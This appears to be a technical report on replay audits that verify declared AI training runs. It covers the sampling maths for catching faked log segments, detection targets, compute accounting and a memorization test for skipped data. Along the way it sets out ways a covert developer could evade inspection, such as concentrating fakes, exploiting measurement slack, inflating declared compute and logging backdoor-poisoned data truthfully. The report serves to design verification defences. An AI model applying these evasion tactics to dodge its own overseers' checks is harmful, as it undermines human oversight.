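# How Much of a Training Run a Cheater Must Fabricate to Gain Anything

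## What a replay audit checks, and why the number of faked steps decides its cost

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished weights do not show how they were produced. The company that developed a model may declare what data, settings and amount of computing it used, and a regulator, a customer or a rival government may want to check the declaration. One way is a replay audit, in which the developer keeps a detailed record of the training run, and an outside inspector repeats some randomly chosen stretches of it and compares the results with the record. Most of the technical papers call the developer the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

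Much of the literature proposes replay for use by governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes replay between randomly sampled points of a run as a way to verify treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests re-running part of a country's declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust, to help account for how its chips have been used. A client who pays another firm to adapt a model could also use replay to check that the firm did the work. In all these cases the inspector repeats only a sample, so a dishonest developer may escape detection. The chance of escaping depends mostly on how much of the record the developer had to fabricate.

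### Steps, checkpoints, segments and the log

A training step starts with a batch of training data, which for a language model is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips compute how badly the current weights predict that text, and then the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. An update rule, the optimizer, uses the gradient to make a small change to every weight. In the simplest version, it subtracts the gradient times a constant, the learning rate, from the old weights. The next step starts from the new weights with a new batch. Anyone who has the state before a step, the batch and the settings can therefore recompute the state after it without knowing anything about the rest of the run.

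Developers of large models routinely save copies of the weights during training, but a replay needs more than the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to compute the next update, so the checkpoint must include them. It must also include the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. Without all of these, a replay can diverge from the original run even if it starts from the correct weights.

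The inspector replays training in segments, each made up of the steps between two consecutive checkpoints. The log is the developer's record of the whole run: the data in the order of use, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026), a replay scheme in which a committee re-runs intervals of training on its own hardware, treats checkpoint spacing as a trade-off between finer checking and keeping less evidence. One real example is OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained so that outsiders could replay any step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of about 4.7 million tokens, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the model's state at every step.

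The calculations use an invented example run, which trains a 100-billion-weight dense model (one in which every token passes through all the weights) on 16 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 10^25. It has one million steps of 16 million tokens each. A checkpoint every 100 steps divides it into 10,000 segments, each with 1.6 billion tokens and about 9.6 × 10^20 operations. One segment takes about a quarter as many operations as the whole of OPEN-1B took by the same estimate. If the developer stores each weight and both of Adam's averages in four bytes apiece, one checkpoint takes 1.2 terabytes and the full set takes 12 petabytes.

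### Where the method comes from

Replay checking began as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief who copies the final weights does not have a record of the training that produced them. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that trainers save their weights at regular intervals, together with a list of the data points used in each update and a signature of those data. A verifier then loads one saved state, re-runs the updates up to the next, and accepts if the result is close enough to the saved weights. The same record would let someone who outsources training to untrusted workers check their results. Jia and colleagues had the verifier replay the largest updates from each pass through the data, reasoning that honest updates tend to be small and that errors from a forger's shortcuts would be easiest to see in the large ones. Other researchers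 later found ways to build false records that pass this check.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, and called the record a training transcript. The developer under inspection is a harder opponent than a thief, who never had the true record. The developer did run the training, holds the true log, and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a false one. Jia and colleagues had asked only that forging cost at least as much as honest training, and Shavit left open the problem of stopping a forger willing to spend more.

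*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a training log. A log is faithful if running the logged training would produce the logged checkpoints. It is unique if the developer could not have found a second, false log that leads by honest training to the same weights. Replay tests only faithfulness, so uniqueness needs other rules, such as requiring the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a seed computed from the data set.

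### How an audit runs

The developer first commits to the log with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same one. The developer can therefore hand over the hashes and keep the data private for now, but can't alter the data later without detection. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The provider hashes the record of every step, chains the hashes in order, and seals the chain with the hash of the final weights. A public source of randomness produces the number that decides which steps to replay only after the auditor has acknowledged the seal.

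The seal has to cover the complete run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the trainer commits one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, which cuts the storage for checkpoints by a factor of 5 to 17. But the paper points out that if the inspector makes a fixed number of draws and announces them epoch by epoch, the trainer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk. One remedy it suggests is to check each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the draws in one epoch reveal nothing about those in the next.

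After the draw, the developer opens the selected segments. The inspector confirms that the starting checkpoint and the batches match their hashes, restores the state, re-runs the segment's 100 steps and compares the result with the logged end checkpoint. Shavit would do this on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks, so that weights and data do not leak. The comparison usually allows a tolerance, because different hardware rounds and adds numbers slightly differently. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the segment is faked, because its logged end does not follow from its logged start, data and settings.

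This definition concerns the passage from one checkpoint to the next, which helps the cheater. Suppose the developer alters the weights in segment 4,000 and trains honestly from there on. Segment 4,001 starts from the altered weights and ends exactly where honest training from those weights would end, so its replay succeeds, and so does every later one. The final model carries the alteration, but only one segment in the log is faked. Xia and colleagues make the same point when they warn against counting every state contaminated by a false step as one that a checker of single steps could catch.

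A single false step makes a whole 100-step segment fail replay. A developer who must falsify 1,000 steps can fit them into 10 segments if they are consecutive, but scattering them could make up to 1,000 segments fail. Grouping the false steps is therefore safer for the developer when the cheat allows a choice.

Xia and colleagues ran the whole procedure on a seven-billion-weight model, fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They planted false reports of the loss (the prediction error) at step 19 and of the size of the update at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The random draw selected ten steps. The verifier accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the log recorded an update of size zero but the replay produced one of about 0.085. It stopped there, having replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds. The training itself took 363 seconds.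 In separate timings on another seven-billion-weight run, replaying a step took about 3.6 seconds and restoring a checkpoint about a tenth of a second. The cost of an audit therefore rises with the number of steps replayed, and the number of segments replayed is a fair measure of it.

Passing the audit shows only that the replayed segments agree with the sealed log. The rest of the log could still be false, and a pass does not establish how much computing the developer used in total.

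### Why a sample, and against what kind of cheater

The inspector could in principle replay the whole run, but Choi and colleagues reject this as too expensive, because a government that did it routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Shavit adds that developers' tolerance also matters, and that a 1% overhead on training costs is much easier to comply with than a 20% one. Donaghy and colleagues do want every step of OPEN-1B checked, and propose that many volunteers each certify some of the steps on their own machines. This spreads the work out but doesn't reduce the total. It also requires published data and weights, and a training method that gives identical results on all hardware, for which they accepted a run about five times slower than ordinary optimized training. A developer of a confidential model on the scale of the example run seems unlikely to agree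 to any of these conditions.

The inspector therefore checks only a sample, which leaves the cheater a chance of escaping detection. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how the cheater responds to risk. The usual model is the covert adversary, which Shavit takes from cryptography. This is a developer that would gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. In Choi and colleagues' version, the developer lies only if it believes it will very probably not get caught. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which deals with checking the use of finished models, also assumes a covert adversary, one that misreports a percentage of its computation.

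A detection probability is useful only under this assumption, because the audit comes after the seal and hence after the training. The audit deters a developer who has something to lose by exposure, such as a company facing fines and criminal penalties. A government that expects a decisive advantage from one forbidden model may not be deterred, because it already has the model by the time the replay fails. Xia and colleagues note that deterrence requires enforceable penalties, but their work doesn't test any. An open refusal to cooperate is less of a problem, because the inspector can treat it as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

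### The chance of hitting a faked segment

Let N be the number of segments in the log, k the number of faked ones, and n the number that the inspector replays, drawn at random and never twice. The first draw misses all the faked segments with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, N − 1 segments remain, of which N − k − 1 are honest, so the second draw misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of hitting at least one faked segment is

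P = 1 − [(N − k)/N] × [(N − k − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)].

For a log of 200 units and ten draws, Xia and colleagues give 5.00% if one unit is false, 22.83% if five are and 40.85% if ten are. When n is a small part of N, the fractions barely change from draw to draw and the formula reduces to

P ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

The approximation gives 40.1% for the last of those cases. It always underestimates the chance of detection, so an inspector who relies on it replays somewhat more than necessary.

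The formula assumes that every faked segment fails once the inspector draws it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small networks of up to 500,000 weights. They simulated trainers who stopped early and filled the rest of the log with copies of the last real checkpoint, then replayed ten segments of each run. With 30% of the run fabricated, the approximation predicts that about 3% of the cheaters pass, and 2 to 4% did, depending on the type of network. With 10% fabricated, it predicts 35%, and between 31 and 49% passed. The 49% came from an image classifier, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of these, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment, an unlucky result in a small experiment. In the other, the inspector drew a segment in which the trainer had honestly computed 35 of the 50 steps, and the tolerance was too loose to catch the resulting error.

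A second assumption is that the inspector is equally likely to check any segment. An inspector could instead focus on segments where the log looks odd, as Jia and colleagues did with large updates. Xia and colleagues tested this approach by ranking steps by the reported changes in loss and the reported sizes of updates, then giving most of the checks to the top 15%. For steps with a falsified learning rate, this cut the median audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. For skipped updates, none of which landed in the top group, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random draws. The developer also writes those reports and can smooth the values in them. A uniform draw gives the same chance of detection wherever the faked segments are, so it is the natural basis for a guarantee.

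For the example run, the exact formula gives the following numbers of replays for a 95% chance of hitting at least one faked segment. The last column assumes 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that peak. On this cluster, one segment takes 40 minutes and the whole run takes about 278 days.

| Faked segments (of 10,000) | Replays for 95% detection | Share of the run repeated | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips |
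|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% | 2.8 × 10^22 | 19 hours |
| 100 | 294 | 2.9% | 2.8 × 10^23 | 8 days |
| 10 | about 2,590 | 26% | 2.5 × 10^24 | 72 days |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% | 9.1 × 10^24 | 264 days |

Nguyen and colleagues also get 29 replays for a run with a tenth of its segments fabricated. The number hardly depends on the log's length, because only the faked share k/N enters the approximation. For a 95% chance of detection, n ≈ 3N/k. This rule works well in the upper rows of the table but fails at the bottom, where it gives 30,000 replays for a log of 10,000 segments.

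The second row takes nearly as much computing as the training of GPT-3, which Shavit puts at 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The third would need a cluster that is no longer small, and the fourth amounts to repeating the run. An inspector who sizes the audit for 1,000 faked segments and stops after 29 replays has a 25% chance of catching a faked segment if there are 100, a 3% chance if there are 10, and a 0.3% chance if there is only one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit that uses little computing is almost certain to miss a log that is false in only a few data points, and they aim to catch larger deviations.

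The required confidence affects the number of replays much less than the number of faked segments does. With 100 faked segments, 90% detection takes 227 replays, 95% takes 294 and 99% takes 448. A developer who cheats only when escape is very likely might be deterred by a 50% chance of detection, which takes 69 replays, so 95% leaves a margin for bolder developers. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 99% multiplies the number of replays by six and a half, while going from 100 faked segments to 10 multiplies it by almost nine.

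Closer checkpoints reduce the replay needed to catch a cheat that spans many steps. If a cheat needs 1,000 consecutive false steps, it fills 10 segments of 100 steps each, and the inspector must repeat 26% of the run for a 95% chance of catching it. With segments of 10 steps, it fills 100 out of 100,000, and the inspector gets the same chance by replaying about 2,950 segments, or 3% of the run. This takes ten times the storage, 120 petabytes in the example run. Shorter segments don't help against a single false step, because the inspector must still replay 95% of them.

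Because k and n are interchangeable in the formula, an inspector with a fixed budget can also use it to work out how few faked segments an audit can reliably catch. Replaying 1% of the example run, or 100 segments, gives at least a 95% chance of catching a developer who faked 294 or more. Replaying 20% lowers that number to 14. An audit's detection target is the number of faked segments it must be able to catch with a stated probability. A covert developer will fake as few segments as the intended gain permits, so the target must be no higher than the minimum faking, the fewest faked segments that still deliver that gain. If hiding a useful amount of computing takes 1,000 faked segments, the audit takes less than a day on 1,000 chips. If one faked segment is enough to change the model in a way that matters, random replay alone is close to useless unless it uses as much computing as training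 the model again.

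## Deciding which gains the audit must deny

The minimum a developer must fabricate depends on what it wants to gain. In the example run, a developer that wants to secretly double the computing used to train a model must hide another 10^25 operations, while one that wants the model to learn from a single forbidden document must hide one document among billions. An inspector therefore can't determine how much of a log would have to be false without first specifying the gain. Guarding against the smallest conceivable gain requires replaying 95% of the run.

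### Six things an inspector may want to know

Choi and colleagues list six uses for a training log, each with its own motive for cheating and its own test of success. They leave open how to measure the distance between a false log and the truth, because the right measure depends on the use.

| What the inspector checks | Why a developer would cheat | What measures the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model trained on a forbidden kind of data, such as code for cyberattacks | To make the model seem to lack an ability and so avoid scrutiny | Undeclared data points of that kind, as a share of the declared ones |
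| Whether it trained on more data than declared | To stay under a limit that triggers oversight | Actual data points divided by declared ones (above 1) |
| Whether training started from an earlier model's weights | To hide the earlier data and computing, or to save computing by copying another's work | No amount; the test is how hard it is to build a valid log around chosen starting weights |
| Whether the model has a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input sets off | To hide abilities, or to get into systems that the model will guard | No amount; the test is whether an audit of the code or data reliably finds it |
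| Whether it trained on less data than declared | To save computing, or to keep required data (such as safety training) out of the model | Actual data points divided by declared ones (below 1) |
| Whether it trained on one particular data point | To use copyrighted or unvetted material, or to obscure what went in | Presence or absence of that point |

When the measure is a ratio, the inspector can choose a tolerance. If undeclared training must stay below 10%, a violation in the example run starts at 1.6 trillion tokens, the number in 1,000 segments. At the other extreme, a single document of 8,000 tokens takes up one two-thousandth of one step.

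Borrowed starting weights don't fit on this scale, because a developer can conceal an earlier run of any size with one false statement about where training began. If the rules require starting weights derived from a seed, the developer must also fake a stretch of training from the random start to the borrowed weights, but the length of that stretch need not reflect how much computing it conceals.

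Backdoors pose a different problem, because a developer could record the poisoned text truthfully, and replay would then confirm the log. Replay can only establish that the data an auditor reads are the data the model trained on, so someone still has to find the poisoned text in them.

### Where the target enters the theory

Shavit builds a tolerance into the definition of a false log. Let D be the true sequence of training data and M the true settings, and let D′ and M′ be what the developer reports. The log counts as spoofed only if

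d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃ or d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄,

where d₁ is an edit distance, the number of data points inserted or deleted, and d₂ is some measure of the difference in settings. A checking method is secure up to an effort F if no forger who spends less than F can produce a spoofed log that passes with more than a stated probability. Nothing in this requires the method to catch a log that is false by less than δ₃. The threshold is therefore the detection target, in units of data points, and Shavit gives it no value.

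Suppose each data point in the example run is a text of 8,000 tokens. A step then uses 2,000 texts, a segment 200,000 and the run two billion. Replacing a text takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so replacing all the texts in a segment takes 400,000. If δ₃ is 20 million edits, the developer reaches it by replacing all the data in 50 segments, and the inspector needs about 580 replays for a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. If δ₃ is two edits, replacing a single text reaches it, and the inspector needs 9,500 replays for the same chance of checking the segment that contains it.

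This conversion works for replacements but not for additions. A developer who trains on extra data between two checkpoints and leaves it out of the log could in principle put all 20 million insertions into one segment. Only other evidence can rule that out, such as an unusually large change in the weights or a count of the computing the cluster could have done. The edit distance also counts every text equally, whether it is a weather report or helps to plant a backdoor. Neither distance measures a direct edit to the weights, because such an edit changes no data or settings. One value of δ₃ may work for a limit on computing, but it's hard to see how the same value could work for all six objectives.

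### Why the guarantee starts at twice the limit

Shavit does set a threshold for total computing. If the rules forbid runs of more than H operations, the proposal guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. Chips save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, and inspectors later examine a random sample of the chips. A fingerprint from the first H operations doesn't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped within the limit. Inspectors need a later one, and a run that ends just past H leaves almost no time for chips to save it. A run of at least 2H spends H operations or more past the limit, which leaves enough time.

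Smaller overruns still carry some risk of detection. If fingerprints are sparse, the number of incriminating ones that inspectors can expect to find is proportional to the number of operations beyond H. An inspection with a 90% chance of catching a run of 2H then has a 68% chance of catching one of 1.5H, 21% for 1.1H and 2% for 1.01H. Shavit points out that an inspector can always restore the intended threshold by halving H, but lawful runs between half the limit and the limit would then also produce fingerprints that need explaining.

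Shavit worries little about overruns below 2H, reasoning that a model's loss falls logarithmically at best as computing grows. Under such a law, every doubling of computing lowers the loss by the same amount. There are about 20 doublings between 10^19 and 10^25 operations, so the last one contributes about a twentieth of the improvement over that range. Smaller overruns bring less improvement, though not in proportion to their size. Using 1.5H gives 58% of the improvement from a doubling, and using 1.1H gives 14%.

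The arithmetic is correct, but loss is a poor measure of what a cheater gains. Shavit concedes in the same paper that scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing, do not yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. A developer with undeclared operations can use them for whichever kind of training improves the model most. And if regulators set the limit at H because they expect a dangerous ability to appear soon after it, the first doubling beyond H is the one they most want to prevent.

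So the argument applies mainly to a developer who would use the overrun for more of the same pretraining. If a replay audit of the example run allowed the same factor of two, the developer could hide as much computing as it declares in the whole log.

### Three ways a gain can grow with faking

Extra computing brings a gradual gain with diminishing returns. If each faked segment hides one segment's worth of computing, and the gain is measured in doublings, as the logarithmic law suggests, faking 100 segments of the example run brings 0.014 of a doubling and faking 1,000 brings 0.14. Against an audit of 29 replays, a developer who wanted the highest expected gain and did not fear punishment would fake about 330 segments. That developer would escape 38% of the time, and would then gain less than 5% of a doubling. One who feared punishment would fake fewer. Even a small audit therefore leaves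 little to gain by cheating. An error in the target also does little harm, because a developer who fakes slightly fewer segments than the target gains only slightly less than one who fakes slightly more.

The gain from a changed data mix also grows gradually, but unevenly, because the effect of a text depends on when the model trains on it. Choi and colleagues found that a model's extra fit to a text peaks right after training on it and then fades. The inspector's random draw is equally likely to hit any segment, but the developer can choose the segments where false data have the most effect. The minimum faking is therefore the number of segments the developer needs if it fakes the most influential ones first. Suppose, as an invented example, that the last 1,000 segments account for half of the data's total influence on some behavior, and the developer wants an eighth of the total. If it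 spread the false data evenly over the run, it would have to fake 1,250 segments, and the inspector would have a 95% chance of catching it with 23 replays. If it concentrated them at the end, it would have to fake only 250, and the inspector would need 118 replays for the same chance. An inspector who works from the average effect per segment will therefore overestimate the minimum faking and run too few replays.

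A backdoor trigger does nothing until the poisoned data reach some threshold, after which it works and more data add little. If the threshold is a few hundred texts, they fit into one step of the example run, and the 29-replay audit that made hidden computing unattractive would let the cheater escape 99.7% of the time with the full gain. An audit target slightly above the threshold is as bad as one far above it. Longer runs make this worse. The amount needed for hidden computing grows with the run if the rule sets it as a percentage, but a fixed number of texts becomes a smaller part of the log. For a run ten times as long, with segments of the same size, the inspector would have to replay ten times as many segments to keep the same chance of replaying the poisoned one.

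The gain from skipping training follows none of these curves, because the money saved is proportional to the number of steps skipped. A client who hires a training contractor can set the audit's target at whatever financial loss would be worth a lawsuit.

### Routes that the log does not cover

Replay tests a declared run. Baker and colleagues treat it as one part of a larger task, which also includes accounting for all the computing in known data centers and making sure there are no hidden ones. Shavit acknowledges a similar gap, in that monitoring cannot detect runs below a certain size because of consumer hardware and older chips that lack the necessary security features.

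These gaps limit how strict a replay audit is worth making. Suppose an inspector's measurements leave 5% of a cluster's capacity unexplained, which this report calls the slack. During the example run, the developer could then do about 500 segments' worth of undeclared computing while logging every declared step truthfully. An audit that can catch 10 faked segments takes about 2,590 replays, a quarter of the run, and denies the developer a gain of only 0.1% in computing when the slack already offers 5% without risk. An audit that can catch 500 faked segments takes 59 replays and leaves the developer hardly better off. The effort saved would do more good in reducing the slack.

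The inspector has to make this comparison separately for each gain. Slack alone doesn't put a backdoor into the declared model. To add one, a cheater must either log the poisoned text truthfully and hope that no auditor recognizes it, or alter the weights after the audit. If nobody checks that the model in service matches the sealed hash of the final weights, searching for a single faked segment is pointless, however many replays the inspector can run.

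### Targets fixed in operations go out of date

Better training methods and better data let the same number of operations produce a more capable model. Patel and Han (2026) measured this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with combinations of the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer data were worth a 12-fold increase in computing and the newer methods a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were mostly independent, so they multiply to roughly 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

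At that pace, an ability that takes 1,000 segments' worth of hidden computing today would take 100 in about three and a half years. The inspector would then need 294 replays instead of 29 to deny the same ability. The pace may well differ for large models. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection probably helps small models more, and that much of the work on methods went into making very large runs possible.

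Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that the pace can also change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, uses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models' loss, in log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

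The chart, however, plots loss against release date rather than operations, so it does not separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. On that account, the underlying science would have advanced less abruptly than the jump suggests. A fixed target would still be a problem, because part of the jump would come from research that gets more out of each operation, and that part would have reached the developer's models all at once. Even a target reviewed every few years could be badly wrong for most of the time between reviews.

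Shavit noted that the limit for a given ability shrinks as algorithms improve, and that inspections must then increase. Runs near the frontier might remain easy to detect because they keep growing. This suggests setting the target in different units for different purposes. A percentage of the declared run remains fairly useful as methods improve if the aim is to stop a developer from getting ahead of its rivals. To deny a particular dangerous ability, the inspector has to recalculate how many operations that ability takes each time methods improve.

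Limiting loss instead of operations would account for better pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. But Kaplan (2026), of the rival developer Anthropic, objects in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A developer held to a loss limit could move its undeclared operations into reinforcement learning, and an inspector who sized the audit by loss would count the gain as zero.

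## Hiding undeclared compute

Undeclared computation needs chips, whether it is used for pretraining or reinforcement learning. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of a cluster's capacity during the run, little is left for anything else. A developer who wants more has to free some chips by claiming work that they did not do, and each such claim in the training log produces a faked segment. An inspector who knows the cluster's capacity can therefore calculate the minimum a developer must fake to hide a given amount of compute, but that capacity is hard to determine.

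### Compute accounting

Over any period, a cluster's capacity C, counted in operations, must equal the declared work D plus the capacity that stood idle, I, plus the hidden work U:

C = D + I + U.

Baker and colleagues call the comparison compute accounting. The inspector estimates C, confirms D by replay, checks the idle time, and looks at what remains. Ideally nothing remains, but measurement errors leave some slack.

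*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates the operations a cluster performed by multiplying the peak rate of a chip, its utilization (the share of the peak rate it achieves), the seconds it was active and the number of chips. On 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, the example run takes 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days. An inspector can count the chips, time them with electricity meters and compare their peak rate with that of reference chips. Utilization is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report values from below 1% to around 90%, depending on workload, hardware and implementation, and they know of no simple way to deduce utilization from outside measurements.

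Small errors in the inspector's estimate of achievable utilization matter a great deal. Suppose the inspector believes that 40% is the best anyone could achieve on the cluster, but the developer's engineers have reached 44%. The declared run then needs only 91% of the chip-hours. The developer can use the remaining 9% for undeclared compute equal to a tenth of the declared run, without falsifying any segment of the log.

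Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. One is to count chip-hours and assume that the developer ran the declared work as efficiently as the hardware allows, so that any hours left over look suspicious. But an honest developer that reached 40% efficiency where the inspector assumes 50% can't explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Speed varies even on a well-run cluster. For example, Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. In the example run, that variation equals the work of 100 to 200 segments.

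Another way is to estimate the operations directly from measurements such as power draw, and to limit how many the developer may claim per operation that the training needed. The limit is necessary because chips often repeat calculations. Training code may discard intermediate results to save memory, then compute them again later. Recomputing all of them takes about two operations per weight per token beyond the usual six. A replay produces the same weights whether or not the original run recomputed anything, so a developer who kept the results in memory but claims to have recomputed them all has room for another third of the declared run without faking a segment. A developer can also hide compute by declaring code that includes calculations with no effect on the result, and never running those calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the code for them, but consider this the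 most difficult of their remedies for inflated declarations.

The inspector can also check whether each chip's power draw over time matches the pattern the declared work would produce. The inspector must know the expected pattern, and the check fails if a developer can compress a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping that pattern. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a developer can do this.

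### How many segments free enough chips

Let s be the slack as a share of capacity. The developer can hide sC operations without touching the log. To hide more, it must skip declared work. An honest segment takes D/N operations, where N is the number of segments. Producing a faked one also takes some computing, a fraction c of the honest cost, so each faked segment frees (1 − c)D/N operations. The slack and the k faked segments together must cover the hidden work:

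U ≤ sC + k(1 − c)D/N,

and therefore

k ≥ N(U − sC) / ((1 − c)D).

Suppose the developer of the example run wants to hide 9.6 × 10^23 operations, equal to a tenth of the declared work, and the declared run fills the cluster, so that C = D.

| Slack | Cost of a faked segment, relative to an honest one | Minimum faking | Replays for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 segments | 29 |
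| 6% | 0 | 400 | 74 |
| 6% | one fifth | 500 | 59 |
| 10% or more | any | 0 | no number is enough |

Each percentage point of slack lowers the minimum number of faked segments by 100. This does little harm at first, but the number of replays the audit needs rises steeply as the slack approaches U. With 9% slack, the developer needs to fake only 100 segments, and the inspector needs 294 replays. With 9.9% slack, the developer needs to fake only ten, and the inspector must replay a quarter of the run.

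The slack is a share of the whole cluster's capacity, so if the declared run takes up only half of that capacity, a slack of 6% amounts to 12% of the run, and the minimum in the example drops to zero. The other half has declared workloads too, such as answering users' requests, and a developer who can falsify those records more safely than the training log will do so. The formula therefore gives the minimum for the training log only if the inspector checks everything else on the cluster at least as well as the log.

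The more compute a forgery takes, the fewer chips it frees for undeclared work. Copying a checkpoint takes almost no compute, so c, the compute needed for forging as a fraction of honest training, is close to zero for the crudest fakes. A forgery that takes as much compute as honest training has c = 1 and frees no chips. The forger who worried Shavit, one willing to use more compute than the original training, therefore doesn't threaten compute accounting as long as the forging happens on the same chips in the same period. If the developer can wait months before sealing the log, it can forge the segments later with spare capacity, and c is again close to zero for the period in question. An inspector should therefore require the hashes soon after each checkpoint.

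### Data subtraction and the test for it

A developer can free chips through data subtraction, which means logging data that the model never trained on. Data addition, or training on data that the log omits, uses up chips. Choi and colleagues note that combining the two makes the addition harder to detect, because the segment still contains the right number of data points and the weights change by about the usual amount.

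Choi and colleagues use the brief peak in a model's fit to a text, just after training on it, to test for subtraction without any retraining. The inspector draws a small sample of the texts logged for a segment and measures how much the model's fit to each one improved between the start and end checkpoints. The inspector does the same for held-out texts, which the model never saw, and finds the level that separates the worst tenth of them from the rest. Texts that the model did train on should rarely fall below that level. Texts that it skipped should behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them should fall below. The test value is

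λ = (share of logged texts below the level) / (share of held-out texts below the level).

If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment's data, λ should be at least κ. Suppose 1% of trained texts and 10% of skipped ones fall below the level, and the developer skipped half of the data. Then 5.5% of the logged texts fall below the level, and λ = 0.55. This is slightly higher than κ = 0.5 because some trained texts fall below the level by chance.

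Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, tested on a 1% sample of the data, and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. λ stayed low for honest segments, and the test consistently separated them from segments with even a small subtraction. The test also gave low values for honest segments of models with 410 million and one billion weights, though not for one with 70 million, which is encouraging for large models. However, with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, honest segments of the billion-weight model already had a λ of about 0.05, so a 5% subtraction would be hard to distinguish from honest training.

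A high λ marks a segment as worth replaying but does not prove that the developer skipped anything. Choi and colleagues put the compute needed for their new tests at 1.3% of the training compute if the inspector samples 1% of the data in every segment. In the example run, the same compute would cover 133 replays, which would have a 95% chance of catching a developer who faked about 220 segments. Random replay alone therefore takes less compute to catch the 400 or 1,000 faked segments in the table. The memorization test is more efficient when the slack is close to U and the developer needs to fake only a few dozen segments.

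The memorization test also limits how much data a developer can skip within a segment, which raises the minimum number of segments it must fake. A developer who skips a fraction κ of a segment's data must still train on the rest, so the faked segment takes c = 1 − κ of the honest compute. To hide a tenth of the example run with no slack, the developer must fake 1,053 segments if it skips 95% of the data in each, and 2,000 if it skips half. If it skips only 5%, it would need 20,000 segments, twice as many as the run has, so it can hide at most 5% of the run. Hiding that much requires faking every segment, so a single replay would expose the developer if the tolerance is tight enough to show the effect of the missing data. Skipping less data per segment makes each fake harder to detect with the memorization test, but it also requires more fakes, so a random replay is more likely to select one.

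### How much work a power meter can miss

All of this depends on the size of the slack. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate so far of how much hidden work a developer could do without raising a cluster's electricity use above what the declared work could explain. The estimate assumes that the inspector trusts the meter and that the declared work really ran. Replay has to establish that the declared work ran, and any hidden work made possible by faking segments is additional to the paper's figures.

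A chip's power draw is the rate of operations times the energy per operation, plus an overhead for leakage, cooling and idling. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, where in memory they are, and the voltage, all of which the developer controls. The inspector has to allow for an honest run that used as much energy as possible, so a developer that does the declared work with as little energy as possible can use the difference for hidden work.

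Let h be the declared work as a share of what the chips could do at their peak rate. Hidden work, as a share of the same peak capacity, can't exceed the energy bound

(h × (e_high − e_low) + o) / e_hidden,

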